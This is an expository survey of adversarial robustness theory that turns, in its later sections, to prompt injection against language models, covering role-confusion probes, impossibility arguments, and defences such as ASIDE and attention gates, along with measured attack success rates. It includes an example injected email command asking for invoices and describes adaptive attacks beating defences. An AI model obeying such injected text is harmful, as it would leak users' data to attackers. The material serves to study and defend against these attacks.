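Experiments also show that size helps only up to a point. In the preprint *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) tried to replicate earlier findings by training 26 small convolutional networks, with between about 10,000 and a million parameters, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. None received adversarial training. Larger networks were generally more robust to FGSM and twenty-step PGD attacks, but the gains levelled off, and some large networks were less robust than smaller ones.

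Borji concluded that the results support the law, but they are weak evidence for it. The main comparison averaged clean and robust accuracy, so part of the trend arises because larger networks classify clean inputs better. Dividing by clean accuracy weakened the trend. With adversarial training, a smaller network can even be more robust than a larger one, as Huang and colleagues' narrowed WideResNet was.

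Borji also argued that full robustness will probably require different architectures, perhaps modelled on the visual cortex. One reason Borji gave is that a network trained on white digits against black will fail on black digits against white, which people read easily, and that adding parameters is unlikely to fix this. The experiments did not test any such architecture, and other researchers' cortex-inspired designs have not yet shown strong robustness under adaptive attacks.

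### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians can analyse an untrained network, whose weights are random, in much more detail than a trained one. The simplest case is a weighted sum w·x, where w is a random vector of length 1. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given input x, so w·x is typically only about |x|/√d in size. Moving x slightly more than this distance against w changes the sign of the sum. For an image whose 3,072 values are all 0.5, the distance is 27.7/55.4, or 0.5, which is also the usual ℓ2 budget.

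Deep networks behave similarly. Daniely and Shacham proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that random, fully connected ReLU networks usually have an adversarial example at a distance of about |x|/√d from an input x, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their proof required a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues replaced the width condition with a much milder one in 2021, and Montanari and Wu later removed the width condition entirely.

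*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026 preprint) extends the result to convolutional networks. Daniely had already proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, but at a greater distance and without a way to find them. The new proof reduces the distance to the order of |x|/√d and shows that a single gradient step finds such an example with probability at least 95%.

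For example, suppose a network classifies inputs by the sign of its output. At a given input, the output is 1 and its gradient has a length of at least 1. If the gradient changes by at most 1/3 anywhere within a distance of 2 from that input, its length stays at or above 2/3. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2 then lowers the output by at least 4/3, which changes the class. For an input with 3,072 values of size 1, this distance is only 3.6% of the input's length.

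The hard part is proving that the gradient stays this steady. A convolutional layer reuses a few random numbers at every position, so the standard theory of random matrices does not apply to the layer as a whole. Daniely and Mehalel use a Fourier transform to split the layer into small independent blocks, then apply the theory to each block. They assume a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU, though they expect the result to hold for ReLU too. They also assume that every layer has the same grid of positions, while most image networks shrink the grid in deeper layers.

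These theorems show that a convolutional or fully connected architecture does not guarantee robustness, since most random weights fail. They leave open whether some weights are robust. An untrained network's answers are arbitrary, and training produces weights that are rare among random ones. Ordinary trained networks are easy to fool, but a trained LipNeXt network provably resists small changes to most CIFAR-10 test images.

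### The cost of fitting every label

The law of robustness applies only to models that fit some of the noise in their labels, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early might avoid its size requirement. Peng and Yang (2026) give a separate reason to avoid fitting noise. In their January preprint, *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, they prove that a model that fits noisy training data too closely cannot be optimally robust, whatever its architecture or size.

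Their theorem concerns regression, where the model predicts a number. It makes these assumptions:

- The inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube, and their density is neither zero nor unlimited anywhere in it.
- Each label is the value of an unknown smooth function plus independent Gaussian noise.
- The model's prediction for every training input is within δ of its noisy label.
- An attacker can move a new input by up to r, and the error is the squared difference between the model's prediction for the moved input and the true value for the original one.

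Without the third condition, the smallest achievable worst-case error is of order

r^(2 × min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d))

where β measures how smooth the unknown function is. The first term comes from the attack and the second from having limited data. A model that meets the third condition has an additional error. To calculate it, take the training points within r of a new input, find the one with the largest noise, subtract δ from the size of that noise and square the result. If the noise is smaller than δ, the result is zero. The extra term is the average of this quantity over all inputs.

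This extra term exists because the attacker can move a new input onto a nearby training point, where the model has to reproduce that point's noisy label. The argument does not depend on how the model computes its predictions. If δ is large enough, the term becomes negligible and the model can be as robust as any other. Peng and Yang also note that interpolation does no comparable harm without an attacker, because some models that fit every label exactly still achieve the best possible rate on ordinary inputs.

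More data can make an interpolating model less robust, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the attacker can move them by 0.01. With 100 training points, about two are within reach of a typical input, and the larger of their two noise values in magnitude averages 1.1 standard deviations. With 10,000 points, about 200 are within reach, and the largest averages about 3.

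The effect depends on training points being within the attacker's reach, and in high dimensions there may be none. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions, the region within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 of a point covers less than 1 part in 10^3,600 of the volume. If images were spread evenly, an attacker could practically never reach a training image, and the extra term would almost vanish. Real photographs are far from evenly spread, so the harm from fitting wrong labels depends on how often a new photograph lies close to a mislabelled one.

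## If a robust network exists, can training find it?

Training can miss a robust network even when one with the same architecture exists. Theorists have constructed tasks on which no efficient method is likely to find the robust network. They have also constructed simpler tasks on which ordinary gradient descent misses a robust network but another simple method finds one. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs is like either kind of task.

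Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. The data are sufficient, but the search takes too much computation.
4. A practical method exists, but nobody has found it yet.

If the first reason holds, architecture can't help. If the second or third holds, a designer might help by building in knowledge that training can't extract from the examples. If the fourth holds, changing the architecture might be enough to make training succeed. Measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that more robustness is possible than networks achieve, so the first reason is probably not the whole explanation for that dataset.

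### How much extra data robustness needs

The best-known evidence for the second reason comes from Schmidt and colleagues (2018). As Bubeck and colleagues describe it, the task is to separate two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. One training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that withstands ℓ∞ changes of a fixed size takes on the order of √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors.

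An example with 3,072 input values shows where the extra cost comes from. Each value is the label, +1 or −1, multiplied by a fixed but unknown sign, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4. The learner multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy if each value can move by 0.5 |
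|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 2% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. The noise mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs, but large weights help an attacker even when they carry no information. Averaging ten examples shrinks the noise. The theorem applies to every learning method, not just averaging.

Bubeck and colleagues argue that robust learning needs only a limited amount of extra data. A learner could test every candidate classifier on attacked training examples and discard those that fail. A candidate that fails on 10% of attacked inputs has a 0.9ⁿ chance of passing n examples. The 3,072 unknown signs allow 2³⁰⁷² candidates, but after about 20,300 examples the expected number of bad candidates left is below 0.01. More generally, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. They also proved a similar result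 for data that a neural network of limited size could generate.

### Why a vote can succeed where a single classifier fails

An architecture defines a class of classifiers, one for each setting of its weights. The VC dimension of a class measures its flexibility as the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. For example, the class of classifiers that answer "dog" to numbers above some threshold and "cat" to the rest has a VC dimension of 1. These classifiers can give a single number either label, but they can't label the lower of two numbers "dog" and the higher one "cat".

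In ordinary learning, a class of classifiers is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. With enough examples, any member of the class that fits the training data best will do almost as well on new data as the best member. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that every class with a finite VC dimension is still learnable under attack, but for some classes the learner has to return a classifier from outside the class, which is called improper learning.

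The proof uses a class of classifiers like this one. Take 300 pictures of cats, far enough apart that an attacker can't turn two of them into the same altered image. Each classifier answers "cat" to everything except one altered version of each of 100 pictures, so it is robust on the other 200. For every choice of 100 pictures, the class has one classifier that fails on exactly those 100. No two classifiers are wrong about the same altered image, so the class has VC dimension 1.

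Now suppose that only 200 of the 300 pictures ever occur. One classifier is robust on all 200. A learner that has seen 100 examples can choose a classifier that is robust on those, but any choice fails near 100 other pictures, and the learner can't tell from the examples which pictures never occur. On average, at least 50 of these 100 failures are near pictures that do occur, so the classifier fails on at least 25% of attacked inputs. Montasser and colleagues combined larger and larger versions of this task into one class on which every such learner fails, however many examples it has.

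But a majority vote among any three of these classifiers is robust on all 300 pictures, because at most one of the three mislabels any altered image. The vote labels every image "cat", which no single classifier in the class does.

The general method from 2019 could need a number of examples that grew exponentially with the VC dimension, v. Two papers from 2026 removed this exponential growth by training many classifiers on random parts of the data and letting them vote. In August, Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) proved that if the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, a number of examples proportional to v/ε is enough for an error rate of ε under attack. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) independently proved the same rate. It also showed that for any class, about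 v/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the best classifier's error rate under attack. Both rates match those of ordinary learning, apart from constant factors.

In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each classifier trains on a random subset containing, on average, half of the examples, and must correctly classify every allowed alteration of them. If the classifiers that did not train on an example vote wrongly on an altered version of it, at least half of them are wrong there, while every classifier that did train on it is right. A classifier's mistakes therefore indicate which examples were missing from its training. With q such examples, there are 2^q combinations of missing examples, but a class of VC dimension v can make only about q^v patterns of mistakes, so q is at most 60v.

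For v = 10 and 50,000 training examples, at most 600 (1.2%) can fail in this way. But VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. For a network with millions of weights, the bound exceeds the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

These rates describe the worst case, so they are consistent with Schmidt's result. Linear classifiers with 3,072 inputs have a VC dimension of 3,073, so even ordinary learning takes thousands of examples on the hardest data. The Gaussian clouds are unusually easy for ordinary learning, but less so for robust learning.

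Voting can also take a lot of computation. Montasser proved that for some classes of VC dimension v, a learner that relies on adversarial training must run it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times, however much data it has. For v = 10, that is 2,047 training runs. Many natural classes need far fewer runs, and for linear classifiers the number is proportional to v.

Someone choosing an architecture in advance therefore can't assume that one containing a robust network is enough, because training may need to produce something the architecture can't express. A vote among networks is also a network, with one branch per voter, so a designer could choose that larger architecture from the start. But the guarantee depends on training each branch separately on a different random part of the data. Training all the branches together would mean searching a larger class of networks, where the same problem may arise.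 Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that very large networks might gain robustness in a similar way to a vote, but they do not prove a connection.

The guarantee also requires the learner to know in advance which changes the attacker can make, and to find a classifier that resists at least as many attacks on the training examples as any other classifier in the class. Adversarial training only approximates the second requirement.

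### Tasks that defeat every efficient search

Testing 2³⁰⁷² candidates one by one is impossible in practice. A cleverer search may avoid this, as averaging does for the Gaussian clouds, but Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task on which they proved that no statistical-query algorithm can. This large family of methods uses only averages of functions over all the data, each with a small error, and never individual examples. Gradient descent belongs to the family, since each step needs only an average gradient, but a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example does not.

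In the construction, the two classes differ only in a few secret directions. In a simplified version, an input from class A has a value of −1 or +1 in each secret direction, with equal probability. An input from class B has a value of 0 with probability 2/3, and −1.73 or +1.73 with probability 1/6 each. Both distributions have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and an average cube of 0, as the standard normal distribution does, but a class A value and a class B value always differ by at least 0.73. In all other directions, both classes are normal noise.

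With 16 secret directions, any two inputs from different classes are at least 0.73 × √16, or 2.9, apart. Someone who knows the directions can therefore classify every input correctly, even after any ℓ2 change smaller than 1.4. To a learner who doesn't know them, the data look like noise in almost every direction. Bubeck and colleagues used distributions that match the normal distribution in many more averages, and blurred them slightly. There are exponentially many possible sets of secret directions, and each query can rule out only a tiny fraction of them.

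The task described so far is hard to learn even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, the construction adds one more input value, which is 0 for class A and a small number ρ for class B. A linear classifier can read the label from this value, but an attacker with a budget above ρ can erase the difference. A robust classifier has to use the secret directions, and finding such a classifier takes exponentially many queries, even though a number of examples proportional to d contains enough information.

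The robust classifier in this task withstands only changes that are small compared with the length of the inputs. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task whose robust classifier withstands changes comparable in size to the inputs. The task's difficulty rests on a standard assumption in cryptography. One class consists of random bit strings, and the other of strings from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random string.

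A generator that turns 500 bits into 1,000 has at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs. Fewer than one in 2 billion random 1,000-bit strings is within 100 bit changes of any output. So a classifier that labels a string "generated" if it is within 50 changes of some output withstands any 50 changes on nearly every input. But no efficient algorithm can compute its answers, so no network of moderate size can either, whatever its architecture. The team added to the first of the four reasons the possibility that a robust classifier exists but no efficient one does.

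They used a generator built from two secret prime numbers so that finding a robust classifier would be the only obstacle. They conclude that an efficient one exists, because anyone who knows the primes can quickly recognise the generator's output. A learner with only examples can't achieve robust accuracy better than guessing in a reasonable time, unless it can solve a number theory problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. As before, an extra value that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy. Nobody tampers with the training here, unlike in the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

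A network designer who knew the secret directions or the primes could build them into the architecture, leaving little for training to find. These tasks prove that a robust classifier can exist and still be infeasible to find, but their creators chose the data to make the search hard. Nobody knows whether photographs contain a comparable secret. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call hardness for natural data the most important open question for their argument, and note that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images would look like.

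Image classifiers also behave differently from the learners in the theorems. In both constructions, an efficient learner does hardly better than random guessing once the attacker erases the extra value. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches about 74% accuracy under the standard attack, compared with 10% for guessing. Present methods can therefore learn some robust patterns in photographs. The remaining patterns may be harder to find, but the theorems aren't evidence either way.

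### Why gradient descent prefers fragile solutions

A robust network can also be easy to find and still not be the one that gradient descent reaches. Consider inputs with four values and four tight clusters, centred at (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2). The first two clusters have the label +1 and the last two have −1. Two networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units both classify the centres correctly by the sign of their output:

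separate units: ReLU(2x₁ − 2) + ReLU(2x₂ − 2) − ReLU(2x₃ − 2) − ReLU(2x₄ − 2)

averaging units: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₃ + x₄)

At the first centre, both networks output 2. An attacker subtracts 0.5 from each of the first two values and adds 0.5 to each of the last two, an ℓ2 change of 1. The input becomes (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The network with separate units now outputs 1, so its answer is still right. The network with averaging units outputs 0, and any further move in the same direction makes its answer wrong.

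A change must be at least 1.41, half the distance between two centres, to fool the network with separate units. No classifier could do better for all four clusters. The advantage of separate units over averaging units grows with the number of clusters. For 50 clusters in 1,000 dimensions, with centres √1,000 from the origin, a change of about 4.5 is enough to fool averaging units, but separate units withstand changes of up to about 22.

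Gradient descent tends towards the averaging kind because it needs smaller weights. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, the usual losses still reward larger outputs, so the weights keep growing. Their proportions settle towards a solution of this problem:

minimise ½ × (sum of the squared weights), with an output of at least 1, with the correct sign, on every training example

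In the four-cluster example, the averaging network can meet this condition with squared weights that sum to 2.8. The network with separate units needs a sum of 11.3 if it keeps the same thresholds. Its thresholds make it robust, but they reduce its output at the centres, so it needs larger weights.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, turned this idea into a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that every solution training could converge to is fragile, even if it isn't the one with the smallest weights. The theorem requires the training examples to be nearly perpendicular to each other and fewer than the input dimensions. A single change, added to one class and subtracted from the other, then makes the network misclassify every training example. In their experiments, the same kind of change also caused misclassification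 of almost all examples when the training set was much larger than the number of dimensions.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to new inputs and much larger training sets by assuming clustered data. If k clusters in d dimensions have centres √d from the origin, and each label applies to a substantial fraction of the clusters, a change of order √(d/k) makes the trained network misclassify nearly all new inputs. Yet there are networks of the same form that are robust to changes of order √d. The theorem requires at least about ten times as many dimensions as clusters, so the four-dimensional example illustrates it but doesn't meet its conditions.

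Adding hidden units does not help, since both theorems hold for networks of any width. A network may need many weights to be robust, as the law of robustness suggests for noisy data, but training can still leave a network with many weights fragile. Frei and colleagues note that when the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example gives a robust classifier. The obstacle on this task is therefore not a lack of data or computation, which makes it a clear case of the fourth reason.

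The theorems describe networks whose training loss has become very small. *Feature Averaging* (2024) examines in more detail how two-layer ReLU networks change during training on similar data, and finds that each hidden unit tends to learn a weighted average of the useful features.

A different activation function can change this outcome. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied classes made up of several subclasses, similar to the clusters above. Their analysis suggests that ReLU units learn the average direction of a class, while units with a polynomial version of ReLU learn the centres of individual subclasses. With K subclasses and inputs of a fixed size, changes of order 1/√K can fool the ReLU network, but the polynomial network withstands changes whose size does not shrink as K grows.

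A simplified calculation shows why a power could have this effect. A hidden unit whose incoming weight vector has length 1 responds to each of the first two centres in the example with 1.41 if it averages the two clusters, or with 2 and 0 if it specialises in one. With plain ReLU, averaging gives the larger total response (2.8 against 2), but if the unit cubes its response, specialising does (8 against 5.7). Training that rewards larger outputs would then favour specialised units.

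Min and Vidal report that shallow networks with their activation function were also much more robust on real data. This is direct evidence that architecture can change which solution training finds. The benefit for deep networks with adversarial training is less clear. Yu and colleagues gained only a few points in that setting by retuning the activation function.

Adversarial training changes the solution in another way, because it penalises fragile networks directly. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved that it can succeed for a simplified transformer with one attention layer. In their data, one patch of each image contains a fixed signal that depends on the class, and the other patches contain noise. If the signal is strong enough and the attacker's budget per patch, τ, is smaller than the signal's length s, the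 training loss under attack approaches zero and the error on new attacked images is at most

exp(−C × d × SNR² × (1 − τ/s)²)

where d is the number of values in a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. At τ = s/2, the exponent is a quarter of its value without an attack, so a bound of one error in a trillion becomes one in a thousand.

In this analysis, attention works only at small budgets. At moderate budgets, the attack prevents the network from learning which patch to attend to, so the network gives every patch nearly the same weight and behaves like a linear classifier. It still becomes robust because a linear classifier is enough for these data, though it would not be enough for photographs of cats and dogs.

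## Could a different language model architecture stop prompt injection?

No architecture tested so far stops prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model processes, such as an email or a web page. Two changes to the transformer have made these attacks less successful, and one of them held up much better than an earlier defence when attackers adapted to it. According to two proofs from 2026, complete prevention is impossible for broad classes of systems, but neither proof rules out a safe architecture. Software outside the network places the firmest limits on what an attacker can achieve.

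### Instructions and data in one sequence

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The transformer processes all the vectors as one sequence, using attention to pass information from earlier positions to later ones, and computes a probability for every possible next token.

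Suppose a company's assistant receives the instruction "Summarise this email", followed by an email containing the sentence "Send me the March invoices". The word "send" has the same vector in the email as it would have in an instruction from the company. The network has been trained to carry out requests, and the vector doesn't show that this request is only text to summarise, so an assistant that can send files might send the invoices.

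Developers try to prevent prompt injection with role tags, special tokens that mark the start and end of the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools such as a web browser. They also train the model to give some roles priority over others. But the tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark, and the network has to learn to treat that text according to its role.

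### How models tell roles apart

Models often fail to learn this. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured which role a network assigns to each token. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five different roles, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the network's internal values. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

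They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. In four models, the probe still gave the messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text and at most 20% of being tool output, so the style of the text had more influence than the tag. A token's position also mattered, since the longer a system prompt was, the less its later tokens registered as system text.

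This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the malicious command the same and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group where the command registered least as user text, and in 70% in the group where it registered most. The surrounding text could have influenced the model in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that role confusion caused all of the difference. The four probed models were fairly small, with 20 to 120 billion weights.

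### Why text has no perturbation budget

For images, a budget such as 8/255 in ℓ∞ defines a set of changes that rarely alter the correct answer. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for text. Counting changed words does not work, because deleting only "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses its meaning. "Kindly settle the attached bill" also means much the same as "please pay this invoice", though the two share no words.

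A distance that compares token vectors position by position finds a large change when one word is inserted at the start of a document, because every later token moves along by one. Most points near a word's vector also match no token, so an attacker who can only write text could never use them. Even if designers settled on a distance between vectors, standard attention has no global Lipschitz bound that could turn that distance into a certificate of robustness.

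A limit on the size of an attacker's change does not describe prompt injection well. Someone who writes an email controls all of it, so it is more natural to limit which part of the input the attacker controls. But a defender can't require the output to stay the same for every possible email, because a summary should change when the email does. The email has to affect the content of the answer without changing the task, and researchers have not agreed on a mathematical definition of that distinction.

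### A claimed proof about shared embeddings

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no defence inside a standard transformer can guarantee complete protection. Their June preprint rests on three premises:

1. Instructions and outside text pass through the same embedding and attention layers, and the outside text can affect decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool.
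2. Nothing in the architecture permanently marks where each token came from.
3. The same content can take a vast number of forms, and the model has learned to treat them alike only from a finite set of examples.

The second premise matters because, without a mark, the network has to infer the source from the vectors. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for guessing the source of a vector is

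½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if vectors from the two sources have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. A TV of 0.9 would mean at least 5% errors. Among embedding vectors the overlap is certain, since 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages.

Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for deeper layers, where the vectors also carry information about their context. They measured how far apart the two sources were inside Llama 3.1 8B and found that the difference peaked in the early-middle layers and then declined. But their measure can't establish overlap, because it can take the same values for distributions that do not overlap.

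Standard transformers satisfy the first premise, and ordinary language satisfies the third. It is less clear whether the second holds. Pant and colleagues argue that an attacker can forge role tags by typing them, but Ye and colleagues note that in modern systems the software inserts the tags and users do not control them. A system can therefore keep genuine tags out of an email, although experiments by Ye and colleagues show that the network may not follow the tags it receives.

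The main weakness is the last step of the proof. Pant and colleagues show that correct behaviour on a finite set of examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on every other form of the same content, but it does not follow, as they conclude, that the model must fail on some form. A network that learned from 1,000 examples to call a number even when its last digit is even would be right about infinitely many numbers that were not in its training examples. Formal verification can also prove that a trained image network gives the same answer for infinitely many inputs. The argument shows that finite testing cannot certify a language model, but not that every such model is vulnerable.

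The property they use also differs from resistance to prompt injection. It requires the model's decisions to have exactly the same probabilities for any two texts with the same meaning, without defining "same meaning". A model would satisfy this requirement if it obeyed every injected command, regardless of wording, and would violate it if rewording a command changed its probability of refusing from 99.00% to 99.01%.

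Pant and colleagues exempt architectures that enforce separation between instructions and data. These include models that process the two in separate encoders, models that block attention from one to the other, and systems in which outside software makes the decisions.

### A theorem about filters in front of the model

The other impossibility result concerns wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved in April that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

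- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility by leaving every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, so every rewritten prompt is safe.

The proof also assumes that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it has no gaps, and that a continuous score measures how harmful the model's response to each prompt is. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's harm score equals its position, and a prompt is safe if its score is below 0.5. The wrapper must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. Since it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, even though 0.5 is not safe.

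A wrapper that isn't continuous can avoid this problem by mapping every prompt at 0.5 or above to 0. A wrapper for real text can avoid it too, because two different prompts always differ by at least one token. This leaves gaps in the space of prompts, so no series of prompts can get ever closer to a boundary. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, in which a wrapper that replaces the unsafe prompt with the safe one has all three properties.

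Their first reply is that a continuous function can always be drawn through a finite set of measured scores. The theorem applies to that function, but the point where the wrapper fails may not correspond to any text a person could type. Their second reply is a version of the theorem for finite sets, which shows that a complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. This is usually harmless, since replacing every dangerous prompt with the same harmless one is a reasonable defence.

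Under a stronger theorem, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if harm rises steeply enough at the boundary compared with how much the wrapper can lower it. To test this, Bhatt and colleagues mapped GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid whose axes measured how indirectly a prompt made its request and how strongly it appealed to authority. Of 82 positions on the grid, 66 were unsafe. With a smooth simulated wrapper, 68 were unsafe, and the theorem had predicted three of them. But the researchers had designed this wrapper to move prompts almost sideways instead of towards safety. A discontinuous wrapper that could move prompts up to eight steps on the grid left none unsafe.

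Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs by computer, so any doubt concerns the premises. They state that their results do not cover changes to the model's architecture or training, output filters, or systems that reject some prompts outright.

### Giving data a different embedding

Computers have a similar problem when an attacker gets a program's data to run as code, and one remedy is to mark parts of memory as not executable. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a comparable mark. It keeps the usual vector for a token in an instruction but rotates the vector by 90 degrees when the same token appears in data. To do this, it divides the vector into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The rotation adds no weights and loses no information. The software around the model decides which tokens are data, so an attacker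 can't remove the mark by changing the text.

The network still has to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues trained six language models on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and data, with no attacks among them. They trained standard versions of the same models on the same examples, using tags and a written explanation to mark the data. Averaged over the six models, fixed sets of attacks in outside text succeeded this often:

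| Test | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, in-domain | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, out-of-domain | 45% | 36% |

ASIDE's benefit varied widely by model and test. On the last test, the attack success rate fell from 24.3% to 10.8% for Mistral 7B but rose from 45.3% to 50.2% for Llama 2 7B. When users attacked the model directly, ASIDE lowered the rate by about nine percentage points on two tests, by less than three on another, and not at all on a fourth.

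The rotation seems to cause much of the improvement. When Zverev and colleagues left the injected text's vectors unrotated in an ASIDE model, the model followed the injection almost twice as often. An earlier design, which adds a learned vector to data tokens instead of rotating them, barely helped. A probe could separate instructions from data perfectly in the first layers of both designs, but it could no longer do so in the later layers of the earlier design.

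A processor refuses to run memory marked as data, whereas ASIDE only gives the network a clearer signal of which text is data. Pant and colleagues count ASIDE among the designs that escape their theorem, but that does not make it safe, because outside text still reaches the model's decisions through attention, and the model still learns how to treat that text from a finite set of examples. The tests of ASIDE also covered only single exchanges and attacks not adapted to its design. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that published defences for language models had mostly failed under stronger, adaptive testing.

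### Gates on attention

In October 2026, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, changed the attention layers instead. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. The new design sorts tokens into three channels for trusted text, untrusted text and the tags of the chat format. Every head then has a learned gate between 0 and 1 for each pair of channels, and the attention that token i pays to token j is proportional to

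gate(channel of i, channel of j) × exp(score of j for i)

If a head would otherwise give a trusted and an untrusted token equal attention, gates of 1 and 0.1 change their shares to 91% and 9%. A head that picks out instructions can learn to ignore an email almost completely, while another head still processes its contents. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, so nine gates per head add 46,080 parameters. Training changes only these.

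Shilov and colleagues compared the gates with SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to ignore injected instructions. Both used the same kind of training data, including examples of injections. The adaptive attacks came from language models trained to defeat particular targets without access to their weights. The table gives the success rate of the best of these attacks, along with that of a fixed set:

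| Model and attack | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, fixed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, adaptive | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, fixed | 16% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, adaptive | 99% | 82% | 1% |

On the fixed attacks alone, GPT-OSS-20B would have seemed perfectly safe without any added defence. The adaptive results strongly favour the gates, but they may overstate the protection, because a better-trained attacker might do more damage. Attackers trained against SecAlign did better against the gated models than attackers trained on the gated models themselves. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the attackers trained on the gated models succeeded too rarely in training to learn much.

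The gates did not stop an attack with full access to the weights. Shilov and colleagues had no norm to bound the attack, so they limited it to 120 added tokens and a fixed amount of computation. It reached a 50% success rate against the gated GPT-OSS-20B, though it needed 2.6 to 3.6 times as much computation as it did against the other two versions.

They also tested ASIDE on GPT-OSS-20B and found that the model could no longer use tools properly, completing about 10% of tasks on one test of agents and almost none on three others. Three of the researchers had helped to create ASIDE, so an unfair implementation is unlikely to explain the result. Shilov and colleagues attribute similar losses on other tests to retraining the whole network on a narrow set of examples, so the rotation may not be the cause.

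The gates generally preserved the models' abilities, with some exceptions. On one test of agents, Llama-3.3-70B completed 18.3% of tasks with the gates and 33.7% without them. GPT-OSS-20B also warned the user about injected instructions less often, with its detection rate falling from 11.0% to 3.1%. The method does not work directly with linear attention, which saves compute by never calculating a separate weight for each pair of tokens.

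### Ignoring a command or processing it

A model can resist an injection by ignoring text it was supposed to process. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that detects this. In one example, the model has to list every university in a document that contains the inserted question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that obeys the inserted text answers "California", one that processes it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

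Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defences on 1,168 such examples. They defined security as the share of cases in which the model did not obey the inserted text, and fidelity as the share in which it did not ignore that text. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, at 96.5%, but its security was only 47.8%. With SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3% and fidelity fell to 71.0%. No combination did well on both measures, even though the inserted text was fixed in advance and not adapted to the defence.

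The defences in this study included ASIDE but not attention gates. Because most of the gates reduce attention to outside text, they might make a model leave out material it should translate or copy, which the attack success rate would not measure.

### Enforcing the separation outside the network

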